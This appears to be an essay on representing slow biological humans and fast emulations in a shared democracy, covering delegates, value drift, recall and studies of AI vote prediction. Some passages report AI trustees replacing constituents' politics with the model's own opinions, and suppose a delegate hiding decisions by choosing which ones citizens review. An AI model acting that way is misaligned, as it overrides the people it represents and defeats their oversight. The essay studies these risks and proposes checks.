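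Researchers know little about how the pace of life affects democratic decisions, even among humans. In *SLOMODEMO*, the political scientist Kees van Kersbergen proposes to study eight democracies over time. He wants to measure how far social life has accelerated, how much this disrupts lawmaking, and when citizens and politicians prefer quick solutions to democratic procedure. The last question matters most for a mixed-speed society, because every remedy for the difference in speed requires some citizens to wait or others to hurry.

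The number of shared decisions matters as much as how fast opinions change. If fast and slow citizens needed to agree on ten things a year, they could slow down or speed up to meet, debate and vote on all ten. If their economies were so closely linked that they had to settle thousands a year, biological humans could not vote on them all, however often votes were held, and would need someone faster to decide on their behalf.

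## Fast representatives for slow citizens

Citizens who can't keep up with thousands of shared decisions a year could authorise a delegate, meaning a person, copy or AI system that decides on their behalf. A delegate running at *s* = 1,000 could follow every debate, but it would do far more in a day than a slow citizen could check.

### One power cut, three delegates

Suppose a power station fails at noon, and the common parliament must ration electricity between data centres, hospitals and farms. Its members debate for 30 subjective days at *s* = 1,000, which takes 43 calendar minutes, and then vote. A biological human farmer needs power for irrigation pumps, and a retired milli-em needs its computer to stay on.

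The farmer's district could elect an emulation and instruct it in advance to keep the pumps running. During the debate the emulation learns that hospitals will run short unless the pumps stop overnight, and asks the farmer whether stopping them is acceptable. If the farmer answers in ten minutes, the emulation has waited almost a subjective week, and the debate is long enough for only four such exchanges. The emulation accepts the shutdown in return for compensation, votes and sends a one-page report. By the time the farmer reads it at six that evening, the emulation has lived another seven months.

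Nobody can consult the retiree, who experiences the whole debate as 2.6 seconds. The government could start a copy from the retiree's latest saved state and run it at *s* = 1,000. The copy needs no instructions, because it remembers what the retiree wants. It argues for a month, votes, writes a note to its original and ends. Hanson expects emulations to see such an ending as a part of themselves they choose not to remember, rather than as death. If the copy lived on, it would raise the usual question of whether copies get votes.

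The copy's subjective month would cost as much as 82 years of the retiree's normal life, so somebody else would have to pay. Hanson expects the earliest brain scans to destroy the brain, so most biological humans could not use this method at first.

The third option is an AI system trained on the farmer's views. The farmer rates some past proposals and answers questions about priorities. The system then predicts and casts the farmer's vote on each new proposal. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) calls such a system a digital twin. It never has to wait for the farmer's answer before voting, and its report lists the votes it cast. But a system that only predicts votes would not have proposed the deal over the pumps.

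A commenter in *Ideas wanted* suggested building a representative from memories that citizens contribute, so that a leader would know what it is like to be poor or to lose a child. Merging similar memories would stop people from gaining influence by copying themselves. The farmer might like a representative who remembered farming. But Hanson assumes that people will still understand brains too poorly to reorganise emulations beyond small tweaks, and combining many people's memories would be a much larger change.

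### Instructions or judgment

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin examined an old dispute about whether representatives should follow their constituents' instructions or use their own judgment. Writers usually call the first kind delegates and the second trustees. "Delegate" has a broader meaning here, so "instructed delegate" will mean the first kind.

Edmund Burke made the classic case for trustees in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that "your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment" (quoted in Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, *From Delegates to Trustees*, 2025). Pitkin took a middle position, arguing that representatives need room to use judgment but must stay responsive to the people they represent, and owe them an explanation when the two disagree.

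Fast delegates will mostly have to be trustees. An instructed delegate has to stop whenever something unforeseen happens and wait a subjective week for a reply, even from a prompt human constituent. Conditional instructions help a little. The farmer could write "accept a night-time shutdown if hospitals need the power", but only after thinking of that case. Pitkin's middle position is hard to achieve too, because months or years pass for the delegate before constituents can object to a decision.

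### What a month does to a delegate

For a delegate running at *s* = 1,000, a one-month term lasts 83 subjective years. A delegate elected at a subjective age of 40 would be 123 by the end. If the farmer spent an hour a month reviewing the delegate's work, the farmer would spend about an eighth of a second on each of the delegate's subjective days.

Such a delegate might still be honest. Hanson expects emulations to lie less, commit fewer crimes and become more conscientious as they age, though also less flexible. But an honest delegate can still drift away from the people who chose it. After decades among fast colleagues, it might come to believe that a dry field is a minor matter. One commenter in *Ideas wanted* predicted "massive, swift value drift" among emulations unless something prevents it, and another thought that very old ones might go mad. No human mind has lived for centuries,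 so nobody knows whether these things would happen.

A copy of the citizen would drift as well. After a month of calendar time, the retiree's copy would have lived apart for 83 years, while the retiree would have lived 44 minutes. An AI system whose training has stopped doesn't change, but it would apply the farmer's opinions from January to questions that nobody had imagined then. If it kept learning from the fast society around it, it could drift as a copy would.

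### Slow representatives of fast constituents

The opposite would happen if the common parliament met at human speed. Kilo-ems would have to slow down to attend, so most might prefer to send a representative. During a month at *s* = 1, the representative would age one month while the constituents lived 83 years, so this time the constituents would drift away from the representative.

Fast constituents could supervise a slow representative closely. If the representative paused for five seconds between sentences, its constituents would have 83 subjective minutes to agree on the next one. They could also replace it every calendar day, which for them is 2.7 subjective years, a normal interval between elections, so short terms solve this problem fairly well. A slow representative could follow instructions easily but would make a poor trustee, because its constituents would always have had longer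 to think.

### Fast leaders and sealed computers

Hanson thinks strong central rulers would be more feasible among emulations than among humans, partly because leaders can run faster than everyone else and can give jobs requiring trust to spurs, their own short-lived copies. Using spurs would make government more efficient, but it would also remove a check, since human ministers sometimes refuse orders, resign or talk to journalists.

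Hanson suggests that leaders could reassure wary citizens with a "safe", a sealed computer that lets out only one bit of information. One spur of the leader and one of the citizen go inside, and the leader's spur shows the citizen's spur the secret evidence. The answer that comes out, yes or no, tells the citizen whether they would agree if they knew what the leader knows. The retiree's spur, running at *s* = 1,000, could study the files for a subjective week and answer in about ten calendar minutes.

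The advantage is that the citizen then has to trust only a copy of themselves. But the leader's spur may have spent years preparing to persuade this citizen. Bostrom and Shulman warn that exact copies would let attackers experiment on a mind to find its weaknesses, then use what works on all its copies. The citizen also gets only a one-bit answer with no reasons, and the copy that could explain it is deleted along with the safe.

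Hanson's police spurs would study private information and report only the crimes they found. Spurs could inspect delegates in the same way. Suppose 1% of a delegate's decisions were corrupt and an inspector could recognise them. Checking 300 decisions at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one corrupt decision. An inspector running at *s* = 1,000 and spending a subjective hour on each decision would finish in 18 calendar minutes, and voters would learn only whether it had found corruption. Inspection would work much less well against drift, because drift breaks no law.

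### Guardians for people who can't be copied

Biological humans can't send spurs, so they would need other help. Bostrom and Shulman propose AI guardians or personal assistants that evaluate arguments made by other AI systems. They also suggest limiting human exposure to extremely persuasive AI, perhaps by requiring people to deal with it through a guardian. The farmer's guardian could compare the delegate's report with the parliamentary record and point out, for example, that another member had offered to keep the pumps running.

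The farmer must then trust the guardian. Bostrom and Shulman concede that even if an AI system is trustworthy, humans would find this hard to verify. Their partial answer is a chain of trust, in which each citizen relies on some authority able to check an AI system. If separately checked systems agree, non-experts have a reason to believe them. This could settle whether the hospitals were short of power, but it is less useful for deciding whether compensation was worth a night without water, which is for the farmer to judge.

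### How well AI systems predict votes

Emulated delegates don't exist, but researchers have tested AI systems that predict or imitate people's political choices. Most of these systems used large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

Gudiño-Rosero's data came from an online experiment during Brazil's 2022 presidential election, in which 267 participants made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals from the two main candidates' programmes. After training on half of the participants, the best model predicted 77% of the other half's choices from details such as age, education and political leaning. Guessing would get 50%. The model was also more accurate than assuming that people always choose their own side's proposals. All six main models predicted left-wing participants better than conservatives and centrists, and graduates better than non-graduates. The models date from 2023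 and 2024, so newer ones might do better.

*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026) tested a more recent model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and an older open one, Llama 3.1. Each model was given survey profiles of real American voters and asked how each person had voted in 2012 (3,793 people), 2016 (1,978) or 2020 (5,141). For 2020, both models were right about 85% of the time, and the overall Democratic share they predicted was within about three points of the share that respondents reported.

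The errors were much larger for some groups. Claude put men's Democratic vote 8.5 to 10.6 points too low and women's too high, which made the gender gap about three times its real size. Both models also made voters with no more than a high school education look too Republican in every election. In 2020 both put the Democratic share among Native Americans about 14 points too high, though the sample for that group was only 89 people.

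Asking Claude again did not help, because it gave the same answer all five times for over 99% of voters. Telling it not to under-represent the voter's racial or ethnic community more than doubled its largest racial error in 2012 and 2020. Leaving gender out of the profile reduced the largest gender error by 42% for Claude, but leaving out race made racial errors worse. Whoever chooses the facts a delegate receives about its constituents therefore influences which groups it misrepresents.

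Fulay and colleagues compared the two roles Pitkin discussed. Four models voted on behalf of 100 invented Americans. As instructed delegates, they predicted how each person would vote. As trustees, they estimated how each option would affect the person's welfare in the short and long term, and chose the better one. On issues where experts largely agree, such as vaccination, trustees that favoured the long term usually moved towards the experts. On contested issues they moved towards the model's own default opinion, especially for some groups:

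| Invented voters | Instructed delegate's votes matching the model's own opinion | Trustee's votes matching it |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

The experiment shows that an AI trustee may replace a constituent's politics with its own. Because the voters were invented, it can't show whether real people would have accepted the trustees' choices.

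High accuracy can also hide poor representation. *DAO-AI* (2025) tested an AI voter on 3,382 proposals in DAOs, online organisations whose members vote on how to run them. It matched the final outcome 92.5% of the time, against 76.6% for the average human voter. But a delegate that always backed the likely winner would also score well on this measure, and it would be useless to a minority. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) finds that AI predictions follow the average answer to each question but fail to capture how individuals differ from it, even when the system has richer personal profiles. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar result for personality questionnaires.

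### From one ballot to eighty years

Representing someone for a whole term is harder than predicting one vote. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, judge a representative by the results it gets. Simplified, their measure is

*gap = max | E[V(outcome with the person)] − E[V(outcome with the representative)] |*

Here *V* is how much the person values an outcome, E is the average over chance, and the maximum covers the decision procedures the representative might take part in. A representative with a small gap can use different words from the person's but must get results the person values as much.

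One study tested trained models as representatives, using data from 2,290 people in Britain who had discussed political questions in groups of three to five while an AI mediator drafted a consensus statement. The models wrote criticisms of the draft in place of the participants' own. Another model estimated that, with the larger trained model, participants would find the final statements about as acceptable as the originals, but no participant judged them. The mediator also tended to ignore unusual criticisms, so replacing one person with a poor imitation made little difference. This could make a bad representative look adequate.

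Jarrett and colleagues had models replace people for only one step, and they warn that small errors can compound over several. If a delegate matched its constituent 85% of the time on each of ten linked decisions, and its errors were independent, it would get all ten right about 20% of the time. At the same accuracy, a delegate voting on 12,000 shared rules a year would cast 1,800 votes that the citizen would not have cast. Random mistakes partly cancel out across a million citizens, but mistakes that always shift one group's votes in the same direction do not.

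These studies also tested questions people already understood, over short periods, so they provide little evidence about 83 years of new questions and none about emulated delegates. However, *Generative AI voting* (2024) found that AI stand-ins improved representation most for people likely to abstain. A milli-em that would otherwise miss every vote is in a similar position, so even a mediocre delegate could be better than none.

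### Short mandates, fresh copies, recall and ratification

If a mandate lasted four years in the delegate's own time, human voters would have to choose a delegate every 35 hours, which they could not do. Most mandates would have to renew automatically, so delegates would in practice serve much longer than 35 hours.

Using a fresh copy for each decision would limit drift more effectively. Voters could elect a saved state of an emulation, and the government would run a new copy of it for each debate, so voters would always get the person they elected. But after a calendar month, that person would know nothing of the last 83 years of fast politics, and whoever wrote the briefings would gain much of the power. Opponents could also rehearse against the same saved state.

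Giving every citizen a personal copy would be too expensive. At one subjective hour per decision, 12,000 decisions would cost 1.4 units a year per citizen, where one unit is the cost of running one mind at *s* = 1 for a year. For the example's million biological humans, the total would be more than all the fast emulations spend on running themselves. Citizens would have to share delegates or use AI systems that cost much less to run than an emulation.

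Bostrom and Shulman suggest that earlier saved states of a digital mind could observe the effects of later changes to it and approve or veto them. This idea could be used to check a delegate without losing the delegate's experience. Once every subjective year, a copy of the delegate from election day could question the current delegate and tell voters if it objected. The current delegate would know how to persuade its younger self, so the copy should also hear from the delegate's critics. This seems the most promising check on drift for emulated delegates, because the copy is the person the voters chose.

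Recall lets citizens dismiss a delegate at any time. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) notes that DAO members can already withdraw their voting power from a delegate at any time, unlike voters whose representatives serve fixed terms. But while a human sleeps for eight hours, a kilo-em delegate has 333 subjective days to act. A guardian could suspend the delegate overnight, although a faulty or hostile guardian could silence thousands of citizens.

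The power to recall a delegate is also weaker if everyone chooses the same one. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) warns that one capable AI agent could accumulate many people's votes under liquid democracy, in which people can pass their votes to others, who can pass them on again. It also cites experiments in which people delegated two to three times as often as theory predicted, with worse results than if everybody had voted. Slow citizens would have even more reason to delegate.

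Ratification means that a decision counts only after the citizen approves it. *Votiverse* (2026), a design for online voting, has a weaker rule, under which a citizen's direct vote always replaces the delegate's. That helps only while the ballot is open, and the farmer had 43 minutes. Silence should not count as consent during the waiting period for decisions that are hard to reverse. Indexed Finance, a DAO, nearly lost its treasury to a proposal because few members were paying attention. One member raised the alarm, and others voted the proposal down at the last minute.

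Even a farmer who reviewed one decision every evening would see only 3% of the 12,000 their delegate made in a year. If the delegate chose which decisions the farmer saw, it could hide the rest. A better system would send citizens some decisions at random and others that a guardian had flagged.

### Testing a delegate before trusting it

Because a fast delegate could live through 83 subjective years in one calendar month, officials could give a candidate a long trial quickly, recording its decisions without giving it real power. They could then give 400 citizens the same briefings and ask each to decide one question without seeing the delegate's answer. If about 90% of the citizens' answers matched the delegate's, the estimated rate of agreement would be accurate to within three percentage points. Officials would need 400 citizens from each group they wanted to check, since a good overall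 score can hide large errors for a particular group. They should also ask some citizens the same question twice to see how often people's own answers change, because a delegate can't be expected to agree with people more often than they agree with themselves.

If a fast representative's agreement with its constituents fell over the decades, voters would have evidence of drift and should insist on fresh copies. But a trustee might disagree with them because it had learned something. To find out whether it had, officials could let it explain its reasons, have an equally fast opponent answer, and see whether citizens changed their minds.

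A trial in which a delegate has no power would not reveal how the delegate responds to bribes. Hanson expects emulations to agree to enter simulations they can't tell from reality, and thinks that suspecting a simulation would make them loyal in unusual situations. Officials could therefore test delegates with simulated bribes. But a convincing parliament needs other minds in it, and running a hundred simulated members for 83 subjective years would take about 8,300 units. That is feasible for a few candidates but not for a million personal delegates.

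Researchers could start a smaller version now by having an AI system cast advisory votes for real people on a year of linked decisions. Those people would review a random sample of the votes, and the researchers would publish how often each group overruled the system.
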